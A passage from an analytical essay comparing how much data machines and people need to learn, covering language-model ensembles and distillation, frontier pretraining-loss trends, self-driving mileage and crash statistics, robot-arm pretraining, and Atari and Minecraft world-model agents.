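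The team first changed the weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. A weight stays large only if training on the text keeps pushing it away from zero. The usual setting is 0.1, but the best setting for their larger networks was 3.2, about 30 times higher. The team could then train the networks on the same text 8 to 16 times, and larger networks did better than smaller ones up to 1.4 billion parameters.

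Next the team tried ensembles, training several networks separately on the same text, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and averaging their predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter networks did better than the predicted limit for a single network of any size.

Allen-Zhu and Li proposed one reason. A text often contains several clues to what comes next, and a single network tends to rely on one of them, while separately trained networks rely on different ones. Consistent with this, members of a large ensemble worked best when trained with twice as many passes over the text and half as much weight decay as was best for a single network. Each member overfitted more, but the members made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out.

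| Recipe, on 200 million tokens | Lowest loss, measured or predicted | Predicted data saving at the limit | Data saving of the best model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated text, larger network | 3.75 | none (baseline) | none (baseline) |
| The same with strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| Ensembles with strong weight decay | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

The headline 5.17-fold saving in training text is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large networks. The team trained five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, which together gave a 3.75-fold saving. This second figure is safer, but the extrapolation looks reasonable because the predicted saving stayed above fivefold at every amount of text they tried, up to 1.6 billion tokens. Lower loss also brought better answers, with the best ensemble beating the best baseline model by an average of 9% on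 three sets of simple questions about science and everyday objects.

The cost is very high. A balanced network for 200 million tokens would have about 10 million parameters and read the text once. The five large networks have 700 times as many parameters between them. If each made 16 passes, as the team's rule of thumb implies, training them took about 11,000 times as many operations. (The saving over that small network would be larger than 3.75 times, because the team's baseline already repeated its text and used a bigger network.)

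Developers can confine most of that computing to training. In a method called distillation, Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight networks write new text, then trained one new network, an eighth of the ensemble's size, on a mixture of that text and the original. The single network kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement, so a developer could train the ensemble once and release only the smaller network.

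The team reports a much larger saving for a model that already had general knowledge. They trained eight copies of Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Together the copies averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single copy trained on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The team calls this a saving of 17.5 times. I think that overstates what ensembles did, because the run on 73 billion tokens kept its original settings. Just reducing the batch size, the number of examples the network processes between adjustments, raised the average on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, so a fair comparison would tune the longer run too.

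Q Labs turned the problem into an open contest. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and try to reach the lowest loss on other text, with essentially no limit on computing. In March 2026, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a tenfold reduction in the data needed, achieved within a few weeks of the contest's start. An ensemble of networks with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens. A balanced network for a billion tokens would have about 50 million parameters, so the ensemble was 360 times larger. Slowrun and the Stanford team measured their reductions against different baselines, so the results don't show that Slowrun's methods are twice as good.

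A hundred million tokens is about 75 million words, a little less than the 100 million BabyLM allows, so these recipes work at the scale of a child's experience. Kim and colleagues' fits suggest that loss on their web text would level off at about 1.9 with unlimited data. At 200 million tokens, the standard recipe's loss was about 1.85 above that floor, and the predicted limit for ensembles removes a little under a third of this excess. On the same fits, learning as much from 100,000 times less data would mean removing about 93% of the excess, leaving the loss near 2.0. This calculation is rough because it extends a curve fitted between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens to 20 trillion. It suggests that matching people by this route would take several more ideas beyond weight decay and ensembles, each helping about as much.

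Multiplying these savings by the factor of 8.5 from unlimited parameters would also be a mistake, because the ensembles already get part of their benefit from being large.

### Making more text to learn from

Developers can also use computing to produce training text. The simplest method is the distillation just described, but with a single network of the same size as the student serving as the teacher. Kim and colleagues found that a student trained on a mixture of real text and text generated by its teacher did considerably better than the teacher, reaching a loss of about 3.43. The student improved even though the teacher had learned only from the original text, probably because it combined what it learned from that text with what the teacher had learned, making the pair act like a small ensemble. Mixing in the real text seems essential, because earlier researchers found that models trained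 on other models' output could get steadily worse.

Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining is a more elaborate version. Developers find pairs of related documents in the training text, such as two articles about the same discovery, and train a model to write one from the other. That model then writes many new documents based on the originals, and the developers train the final model on the old and new text together. Ordinary pretraining mostly treats each document separately, so it can miss what related documents have in common. The new documents add no facts about the world, but they make those connections easier to learn. The method takes extra computing to train the document-writing model, generate the text and run the longer final training.

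The cellular automata described earlier need no text at all. Lee and colleagues filled a grid with random symbols and used a small network with random weights as the rule for changing them. They ran the grid forward, used a file compressor to pick out the more complex runs, and turned each run into a long sequence of tokens. To predict the next grid, a model has to work out the hidden rule from the grids so far. This is a form of in-context learning, which small BabyLM models lacked, so practice on automata might help models develop it without billions of words.

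In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt most of the reported benefit. When they repeated the experiment, they at first got a similar result: the head start improved perplexity, another measure of prediction error, by 5.4%. Then they changed the random numbers that represent each token before training, reducing their spread from 1 to 0.02. This improved both networks, but the ordinary one improved more, which closed the gap. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from correcting poor starting values.

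Whether the practice still helps depends on whether its computing counts toward the training budget. When Stern and colleagues fixed the total computing and included the practice in it, practice never lowered the loss on ordinary text, whether the model trained on automata, strings of correctly nested brackets, program code, or an artificial language that required it to look up names. With only 100 million tokens of text available, rereading the text worked better than any of the artificial material they tested. When they added the practice on top of the normal training, automata and brackets did help at 50 million and 100 million tokens, but the advantage had disappeared by a billion.

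The comparison that leaves out the computing used for training on automata is the better analogy for evolution, since a child doesn't have to repeat its ancestors' learning. Training on automata also helped at amounts of text close to what a child hears. So these results weaken the case for using automata to train commercial models more than they weaken the idea of an inherited head start.

The models also quickly forgot the artificial patterns when training on ordinary text began. Mixing the patterns in throughout training prevented the forgetting but didn't significantly improve the models' predictions of ordinary text. If evolution gave people a comparable head start, that head start must be able to last through later learning.

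### Whether leading models now need less text

All these experiments use small models. Leading developers rarely publish how much text they train their newest models on, so evidence about those models' data efficiency is indirect.

The most discussed evidence comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026. It reports the losses of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onward after pretraining alone, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. The typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% at a loss of 0.99 to 47% at 0.76.

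Most of the recent fall in loss came suddenly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the figures for 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. The multiple depends on how one fits the trend lines. The Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as four to ten times.

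A jump in data efficiency could produce this curve, but so could a larger network or more text. The chart plots loss against date and doesn't show parameters or tokens. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a smaller extent to AI automating the work. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and used two years of accumulated research and spare computing in a few months. That would explain both the flat line before 2026 and the drop that followed. I find this explanation persuasive, and it doesn't require OpenAI's models to have become much better at learning from each token.

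The measurement may account for some of the change. A company that puts more code into its training text will get a lower loss on code even if its learning method stays the same. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises the possibility that nobody corrected the figures for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. He adds that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Microsoft's results slightly reduce the concern. Its MAI-2 base model scored 0.819 on the same code with the same tokens, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI, which wrote the code, isn't the only company to get a low loss on it.

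Anthropic published its own curve in December. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies test on different text, so their losses aren't directly comparable.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. In his examples, reported by the Chinese news site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost identical losses, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an index that combines many tests of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scored 137, below o3. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity,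 open weight models improve*, estimates that among models with published weights, ability at a fixed loss rises about half as fast as the ability of the best models.

Models are getting more capable without predicting text any better, but this may come from more experience rather than faster learning. Reinforcement learning gives them much new experience. Patel notes that a student may practise a textbook problem once or twice, while a common method has a model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times. Companies also hire experts in each field to write examples and marking schemes.

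### Less computing does not mean less data

Claims about rapid "algorithmic progress" cause confusion here because they nearly always refer to compute efficiency, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability, rather than the amount of text needed. A new design that activated only half of a network's parameters for each token and still learned equally well would halve the computing but need just as much text. The ensembles save text by using thousands of times more computing.

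There is good evidence that compute efficiency has improved quickly. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues found that the computing needed to reach a given ability in pretraining fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many tests on a single scale and found a faster rate, about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025, including gains made after pretraining. That estimate tracks the model that has used the least computing so far to reach each level of ability. It depends heavily on a few starting points, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a lot of computing for what they could do. Later models could easily improve on these, so I would give more weight to the lower estimates.

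IT之家 also reports Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. This suggests that Anthropic gets more from its computing than it used to. It reveals little about how much text the models were trained on, because that also depends on the size of the network. As a hypothetical example, 10²⁶ operations would be enough to train a network with a trillion active parameters on about 17 trillion tokens, or one with 200 billion on about 83 trillion.

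Some of the gain in compute efficiency could still be a gain in data efficiency. Training operations are roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so if a sixfold yearly reduction in operations came equally from using fewer parameters and fewer tokens, the text needed would fall by a factor of about 2.4 each year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold reduction in text would take about 13 years. Nobody has shown that the gains divide equally, and the amount of training text has been increasing.

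Better text also makes learning speed harder to measure. A model trained on text without spam and duplicates will reach the same ability with fewer tokens, but it hasn't become a faster learner, just as a student hasn't when a better textbook helps them finish a course sooner.

Patel doubts that data efficiency has improved much. He thinks better and broader data explains most of the recent improvement in models, and cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He argues that rivals can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers, but can't copy the details of how it was trained. The short gap gives his view some support, but good ideas also spread when researchers publish or change jobs, and four months may be long enough for some of them to reach rivals.

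A direct test would be fairly cheap by these companies' standards. A developer could train one network from scratch with its 2023 training recipe and another with its 2026 recipe, using the same 100 million tokens for both. It would tune both equally well and compare their losses on new text.

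## Learning to drive and to handle objects

Language models learn from text that people have already written, but for a machine that acts in the physical world, somebody has to produce the experience by driving, demonstrating or simulating the task. Driving is the usual example of how much more experience machines need than people. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel, like LeCun, puts a teenager's driving practice at about 20 hours. Patel says that even counting the teenager's 16 earlier years of experience, this is at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Tesla or Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has needed.

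### From miles to hours

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel up to June 2026. Tesla's Full Self-Driving system (FSD) had covered 18.0 billion miles by 24 November, 7.17 billion of them in cities, according to Amar Ujala's Hindi news report *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*. Drivers supervised FSD on those miles and had to be ready to take over.

The table converts miles to hours using average speeds. For Waymo's driverless miles, it uses the average speed of Waymo's human safety drivers, 12.5 miles an hour. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 5.6 million miles that those drivers covered in 447,000 hours. For Tesla, the table assumes 30 miles an hour because the total includes a lot of highway driving. It also assumes that a 16-year-old has been awake for about 94,000 hours.

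| Machine experience | Hours | Compared with 20 hours of practice | Compared with 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving used in Waymo's study | 447,000 | 22,000 times | 5 times |
| Waymo's driverless miles | 22 million | 1.1 million times | 230 times |
| Tesla's supervised miles | 600 million | 30 million times | 6,400 times |

If the teenager's earlier experience is counted, Patel's figure of three to four orders of magnitude fits Tesla's mileage but is too high for Waymo's, unless simulated driving is included. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions tens of billions of simulated miles. Driving 20 billion miles at the same speed would take 17,000 times as long as the teenager has been awake.

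The two fleet totals are poor measures of learning, though. Tesla's counter adds up the distances that cars report when they park, including miles driven with old software, and doesn't show how much of that driving was used for training. Both totals keep rising after a system has learned to drive, just as a taxi driver may spend 60,000 hours at the wheel over a 30-year career without having needed that long to learn.

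The 447,000 hours of training data in the first row are only five times a teenager's waking life. But the networks that Baniodeh and colleagues trained on them were given the positions of nearby road users, the state of the traffic lights and a map of the road, so their training didn't include learning to see. From five seconds of this history, they predicted the next eleven seconds. After a short further training stage, they could steer a simulated car, and networks trained with more computing failed less often. The total experience used to train a working robotaxi is therefore probably well above 447,000 hours, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

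### What a driving test leaves out

A teenager with 20 hours of practice also hasn't reached the same level of skill as a Waymo car. By Waymo's calculations, human drivers in the cities where it operates have 0.21 crashes that cause serious injury or death per million miles, while its own cars have 0.01. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described in Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, found that over 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The exception was Austin, where Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

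The human rate works out at one serious crash every 4.8 million miles. Clubic reports that Waymo compares its 271 million miles to more than 300 lifetimes of driving. That makes a lifetime about 900,000 miles, so most people never have such a crash. A learner who drives for twenty hours at 25 miles an hour covers 500 miles. Over that distance an average driver has about one chance in 10,000 of a serious crash, so a learner can get a licence without anyone finding out how they would react when a car cuts across three lanes. The public accepts that new drivers crash more often than experienced ones, but it would not accept the same record from a robotaxi company.

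A developer therefore has to drive a great many miles just to check the system. If crashes happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in m miles is e^(−rm). To show with 95% confidence that a car with no crashes is safer than people, a developer needs that chance to be below 5% at the human crash rate, so m must be at least 3/r. For serious crashes, that is 14 million miles, or more than a million hours in city traffic, during which the car may learn almost nothing. Fatal crashes are rarer still, and Clubic notes that Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to analyse them separately.

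Rare events make learning slower too. Most driving data shows cars doing uninteresting things such as going straight, and Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly why their networks needed so much of it. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare situations to the training data helped more than adding random ones. Waymo creates rare situations in simulators where the other traffic reacts to its car, because encountering them all on the road would take too long.

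Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that safe unsupervised driving may take roughly 10 billion miles of training data because of this "long tail" of rare situations, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026). The fleet passed that figure without becoming driverless, as Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reported. It has since added another 8 billion miles, and owners still have to supervise. Tesla's separate robotaxi service reached 10 million autonomous miles in December, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether the total included supervised trips.

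Tesla's supervised fleet has covered 66 times as many miles as Waymo's driverless fleet, but Waymo is far ahead in driverless service. Waymo attributes much of its success to lidar, radar and detailed maps, and calls the maps a powerful "prior". A car's sensors and the information it has at the start of a trip seem to matter more than the number of miles its fleet has driven.

### Experience before the first lesson

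The LessWrong essay answering Byrnes agrees with the reader who replied to LeCun that a teenager starts learning to drive after nearly two decades of pretraining. By the first lesson, they already know that a child may follow a ball into the road.

Some of that earlier experience is in traffic, because most teenagers have spent years as passengers. Baniodeh and colleagues measured how much a network gains from watching other drivers. They trained networks on the paths of other road users, leaving out the Waymo car's own path, and found that the networks could still predict what the Waymo car would do. Ten miles of watching others were as useful for training as two to three miles of the car's own driving.

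A child who rides in a car for half an hour a day spends about 2,900 hours as a passenger by the age of 16. Converted at the same rate as for the network, that would equal 600 to 900 hours of practice, at least 30 times the 20 hours a teenager gets in lessons. This is only an illustration, because children watch the road less constantly than a lidar does, and the network's rate may not apply to people. Still, it suggests that 20 hours is too low a figure for a teenager's experience of driving, even without counting what they have learned outside cars.

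### The size of the car's computer

The essay's other explanation is that the network has to fit in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 (AI4) computer has 16 GB of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each if they used all of it. The human brain has nearly 5,000 times as many synapses as that network would have parameters. A smaller network needs more driving data to make up for its size. The essay concludes that a car's computer limits how reliably the car can drive itself, and that fully solving self-driving may take better hardware as well as more miles.

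Tesla's networks are even smaller than this argument assumes. UA.News' *Musk says Tesla will not install AI5 chip in cars*, citing Electrek, says that a model with 3 billion parameters generates the car's actions in the latest version of FSD. At 4 bits each, those parameters would take up only 1.5 GB, so memory capacity can't be the only thing keeping the model small. Musk pointed to another limit, memory bandwidth, which is the speed at which a chip can read what it has stored. When he cut the memory planned for an upgraded computer from 32 GB to 24 GB, he said that bandwidth would make the larger amount hard to use anyway, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Unsupervised FSD future likely to bring Starlink to every model*. If a network filled 16 GB and the car used all of it for each of ten decisions a second, the chip would have to read 160 GB every second.

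Musk says Tesla's current computer, AI4, is "enough to solve superhuman driving" (Teslarati, *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving*, 2026). His assurance carries little weight, because owners of the previous computer, Hardware 3, were once led to expect that it would be enough for unsupervised driving, and Musk has since conceded that it isn't.

Baniodeh and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained 84 networks of up to 118 million parameters and found that, for a given amount of computing, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed more data. They consider this good news for cars, because developers can improve a small network by training it longer on more driving. It doesn't refute the essay, because the network that makes the best use of computing isn't the one that makes the best use of data.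 Their results also suggest that network size accounts for a bigger share of the error in driving than in language. If error falls with extra data at the same rate as in language, the formula in the previous section implies that unlimited parameters would cut the driving data needed by a factor of about 24, compared with 8.5 for text. That would still leave about 19,000 of the 447,000 hours.

Using a small network in the car also doesn't require a company to collect more real miles. A large model can learn from the real miles and then supply the small one with as many examples as it needs. Waymo distils large models into smaller ones for its cars, and Tesla uses a large model of the road to generate synthetic driving data. The car's computer may well limit how reliably the car drives, as the essay argues, but it is a weaker explanation for how much real driving the companies have used.

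### Eighteen years, then thirty hours

Byrnes argues that no general learning algorithm known today could learn to drive as well as a person from the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, followed by 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. If one could, he says, somebody would already have used it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. He rejects two likely replies, that the resulting network would merely be too big for a car or too expensive to train. He accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of practice with all of Waymo's training data, and says that comparison was not his point.

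In reply, the essay's author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, a program that learns Atari games, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. It would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer. Two years of driving around the clock is 17,500 hours, which is less than a fifth of a teenager's waking life but almost 900 times their driving practice. Success would show that a machine can learn to drive from less total experience than a person has had since birth, but not that a machine with a broad education can pick up driving in 30 hours. Byrnes says no algorithm can do that, and the author agrees that it still requires a few missing ideas.

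Byrnes's argument that somebody would have done it already is weaker. Companies that want a product soon, and can pay people to drive, have little reason to spend years training a general learner first. Researchers could still try his experiment in a simulator, where the network wouldn't have to fit in a car, and a success there would rebut him. Until someone reports such a success, his position is the stronger one.

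Self-driving car companies have begun to make limited use of knowledge gained outside driving. Waymo says that vision-language models, which learn from images and text, help its system interpret scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. These models work alongside a system trained on an enormous amount of driving, so it isn't yet clear how much of that driving general knowledge could replace.

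### Teaching a robot arm a new task

Researchers can directly measure how much earlier experience helps a robot arm learn a new task, because they control what the model was trained on beforehand. The most careful test is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, in which Toyota Research Institute's TRI LBM Team (2025) trained networks on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. These covered more than 500 of the team's own tasks, along with public data from other laboratories. In most demonstrations, a person controlled the robot remotely (teleoperation). The networks learned to copy the person's movements, given the camera images, the positions of the arms and a written instruction.

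The team then fine-tuned the pretrained network on new tasks such as setting a breakfast table, slicing an apple and fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle. For comparison, they trained another network from scratch on each task alone. Both networks attempted each real task 50 times, and the people scoring them didn't know which was which.

In simulation, the pretrained network needed less than 30% of the demonstrations to do as well as the one trained from scratch. The reduction was larger on the real breakfast table, the only real task where the team varied the number of demonstrations. There, a pretrained network given 15% of the demonstrations beat a network trained from scratch on all of them.

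The team also pretrained networks on a quarter of its own tasks, half of them, all of them, and all of them plus the public data. When the networks then got only 15% of the demonstrations for the new tasks, each increase in pretraining improved the results. With plenty of demonstrations, less pretraining might be enough.

Learning a task by copying human movements usually takes hundreds to thousands of demonstrations. If a task needs 500 from scratch and each takes a minute, needing 70% fewer would cut the teaching time from over eight hours to two and a half. After about 300 new tasks, the time saved would equal the 1,700 hours of pretraining.

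The network's two and a half hours taught it only one task, and it often fails at that task. Patel says that a person can learn to teleoperate any robot arm in a similar time, within hours, and the person can then use the arm for many tasks, though he cites no measurements of the learning time. The team made the tasks hard on purpose, and success rates on the complex new ones were low. The network without pretraining never finished setting the breakfast table, so it was a weak baseline for the pretrained network on that task. Pretraining didn't guarantee success on simple tasks either. In simulation, one fine-tuned network turned a cup upside down in only a third of its 200 attempts, and in 89 attempts the robot never moved from its starting position.

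The person controlling the arm also has far more experience to draw on. Toyota's 1,700 hours equal about three and a half months of waking life, and a 16-year-old has been awake for 55 times as long. So in robotics the machine has had less experience than the person, at least within a single project. Patel would reply that the industry as a whole has collected millions of hours of demonstrations and still can't produce a robot that does complex, open-ended work.

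Toyota's experiment supports the idea that earlier experience speeds up later learning, but the effect it measured is far too small to explain the gap in driving. A teenager learns from 20 hours what a network learns from 447,000, so earlier experience alone would have to cut the practice needed by a factor of 22,000. In Toyota's experiment, it cut practice by a factor of three to seven. The benefit was still growing at the largest amount of pretraining the team tried, so a robot with as many hours of experience as a teenager might save much more practice.

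## Reaching human scores on Atari games in two hours of play

Researchers can count every move in a video game, so it is easier to give a program and a person the same amount of practice there than to do so with a robot and a person. Old Atari games have become the usual test of whether a program with no prior training can learn as much as a person in the same playing time. After about two hours on each game, the best program on the standard test outscores a professional player in 15 of the 26 games.

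### The two-hour test

In this test, known as Atari 100k, a program learns 26 games separately, with 100,000 steps in each. At every step it chooses an action, which the game repeats for four frames. The resulting 400,000 frames for each game amount to 1.85 hours of play at normal speed, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025).

Points mean different things in different games, so researchers convert each result to a human-normalized score:

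(agent − random) ÷ (human − random)

Random play scores 0 on this scale and the human player scores 1. In Pong, for example, random play loses by an average of 20.7 points and the human player wins by 14.6. EfficientZero V2, the Atari program from the argument about self-driving, wins by 20.8, so its normalized score is (20.8 + 20.7) ÷ (14.6 + 20.7), or 1.18. A Pong game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so no player could win by much more.

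The human scores are fixed reference values from a professional player, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the same baseline as the performance of a person who has had two hours with the game. The person and the program have therefore had similar practice at the game, but the person had also played other games and lived in a world with balls, walls and enemies. Human world records are far higher than these reference scores.

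### How EfficientZero V2 learns a game

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that learns a simulator of each game, called a world model, and uses it to plan. The program builds on MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned board games and Atari games without knowing their rules.

In the world model, one network turns the latest frames into a list of numbers, called the state. Another takes a state and a possible action and predicts the next state and the reward. A third predicts which actions look promising, and a fourth predicts how many points are still to come. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) points out that a model of this type needs to predict only what matters for planning, so it doesn't have to redraw the screen. EfficientZero V2 also trains the predicted next state to resemble the state it computes from the actual next frames, so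 it can learn from every step, including the many on which it scores nothing.

Before each real move, the program picks up to eight candidate actions and runs 16 short simulations in its model. It tries all the candidates briefly, drops the weaker half and spends the remaining simulations on the better ones. It then plays the best action it found. Training shifts the network's first guesses towards the search result, so the next search starts from better guesses.

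The program also learns repeatedly from old play. A move from its first ten minutes came from a poor player, so the points that followed say little about what a better player would have earned from the same position. EfficientZero V2 returns to the recorded position and searches again with its current model. Its new estimate of the position's value is the average, over all the simulations, of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴴV(s_H)

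Each r is a predicted reward on an imagined step, V(s_H) is the predicted value of the position where the simulation stops after H steps, and γ is 0.997, which makes later points count slightly less. The model is too inaccurate for this early in training, so for the first 40,000 training steps the program relies mainly on the rewards it actually received over the next five steps. It always does the same for the latest 20,000 steps of play.

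This takes a lot of computing. After each real move, the program updates its networks on a batch of 256 stored positions, so it returns to each position about 256 times on average. If it runs 16 simulations each time, it makes roughly 410 million imagined moves per game, compared with 100,000 real ones. Playing 410 million moves at normal speed would take about 7,600 hours.

### Where it wins and where it fails

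EfficientZero V2 has a mean normalized score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. (Calculating these from the individual game scores in the same table gives slightly different values, 2.68 and 1.23.) The median is the better guide because five games (Breakout, Demon Attack, Asterix, Krull and Boxing) account for about two thirds of the summed scores. In Breakout alone, the program scores almost 14 times the human level. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, warn that a few games that are easy for programs inflate the mean in this way.

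The program does worst in games where rewards are rare. In Private Eye, a detective game with a large map, it scores about 100 points, while the person scores 69,571 and random play scores 25. In Freeway, the player scores only by getting a chicken all the way across a busy road. The person makes about 30 crossings and EfficientZero V2 makes none, probably because it never gets a first point it could learn from.

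The program also falls short of people in some games with frequent rewards. It reaches only 10% to 29% of the human level in the maze games Ms. Pac-Man, Alien and Amidar, where a player scores every few moves. These games involve planning a route around pursuers, which may require looking further ahead than the program can with 16 short simulations.

The choice of games also helps programs. Feigenbaum and colleagues note that none of the 26 requires advanced exploration or memory. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) points out that programs are also tested on the same layouts they practised on. That study trained its own program on 200 levels of the Procgen games, which generate new layouts automatically. After 25 million steps, 250 times the Atari allowance, the program averaged 0.40 on new levels, where 1 is roughly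 a perfect score.

### Little progress since 2024

Programs improved quickly at first. Wang and colleagues list a median score of 0.23 for MuZero limited to two hours of play. The first EfficientZero, in 2021, reached 1.09. Both programs started with no knowledge of the games and had the same amount of experience, so the improvement came entirely from a better learning method.

Results from 2026 are no better than EfficientZero V2's. The table also includes BBF, a strong program from 2023. The third column gives the mean of the results after leaving out the highest and lowest quarters.

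| Program | Mean | Median | Mean of middle half | Games above human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBF (2023) | 2.25 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 12 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 2.43 | 1.29 | about 1.3, from its average score in each game | 15 |
| EASimulus (January 2026) | 1.82 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 12 |
| Stabilized deep Q-learning (August 2026) | 1.80 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 14 |

In *From Observations to Events*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced EASimulus, which learns to predict both the screen and the changes on it. They compared it only with programs that don't search ahead, so its record applies only to that group. It scored 100 in Private Eye, the same as EfficientZero V2.

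BBF reaches human scores without planning in a world model. It uses an unusually large network, trains on each piece of experience many times, and periodically resets part of the network to keep it from overfitting to its early play. Feigenbaum and colleagues trained five BBF networks together and averaged their estimates, using fewer updates per step than BBF normally does because they had limited computing. This raised the mean of the middle half from 0.84 to 0.96, while a single network of about the same total size scored 0.72. The five networks took eight times as much computing as one. Like Kim and colleagues' ensembles of language models, they save data by using more computing.

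### Learning Minecraft from recordings

EfficientZero V2 uses its world model mainly to look a few moves ahead. The Dreamer systems, from Danijar Hafner and colleagues, use theirs to simulate experience, and training reinforces the actions that turned out well in the simulation.

The third version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first program to collect diamonds in the building game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Finding a diamond requires gathering wood, making better and better tools, and digging deep underground. Every copy the researchers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play at 20 steps a second.

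Dreamer 4 did it with no live play. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players, including their mouse movements and key presses. It first learned to predict the next video frames from the earlier frames and the player's actions. It then learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe, and to predict when a task had succeeded. Finally, it practised those tasks inside its own simulator, using its predictions of success as rewards.

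The program played for an hour in each of 1,000 new worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found diamonds in 0.7%. Experienced people need about 20 minutes to find a diamond. The program also followed a fixed list of intermediate tasks, so it didn't have to work out the route to a diamond. Learning without live practice is therefore possible, but the program is far below human level at this task.

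The imagined practice helped. One agent started from Gemma 3, a general model of images and text, and learned only by imitating the recordings. It made an iron pickaxe 11% of the time. Dreamer 4 also did much better than VPT, an earlier agent that had learned from 270,000 hours of video, about 100 times as much as Dreamer 4 used.

Another of the team's experiments may matter more for learning speed. They trained the world model on all the video, but included mouse and keyboard records for only 100 hours of it. It predicted the effects of actions 85% to 100% as well as a model trained with all the records, depending on the measure. A machine might therefore learn most of how a world works by watching others, and need only a little experience of acting. Baniodeh and colleagues similarly found that watching other road users replaced part of a car's own driving experience.

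### Hiding what people already know

The Atari result compares a program that starts with no knowledge to a person with prior experience. To measure how much that experience helps, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, used a simple game in which the player had to climb ladders, avoid spikes and an enemy, pick up a key and reach a door. They redrew the game in several ways to remove the clues that people rely on, without changing its rules or the shortest route, and had 120 new players try each version.

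| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks replace ladders and objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
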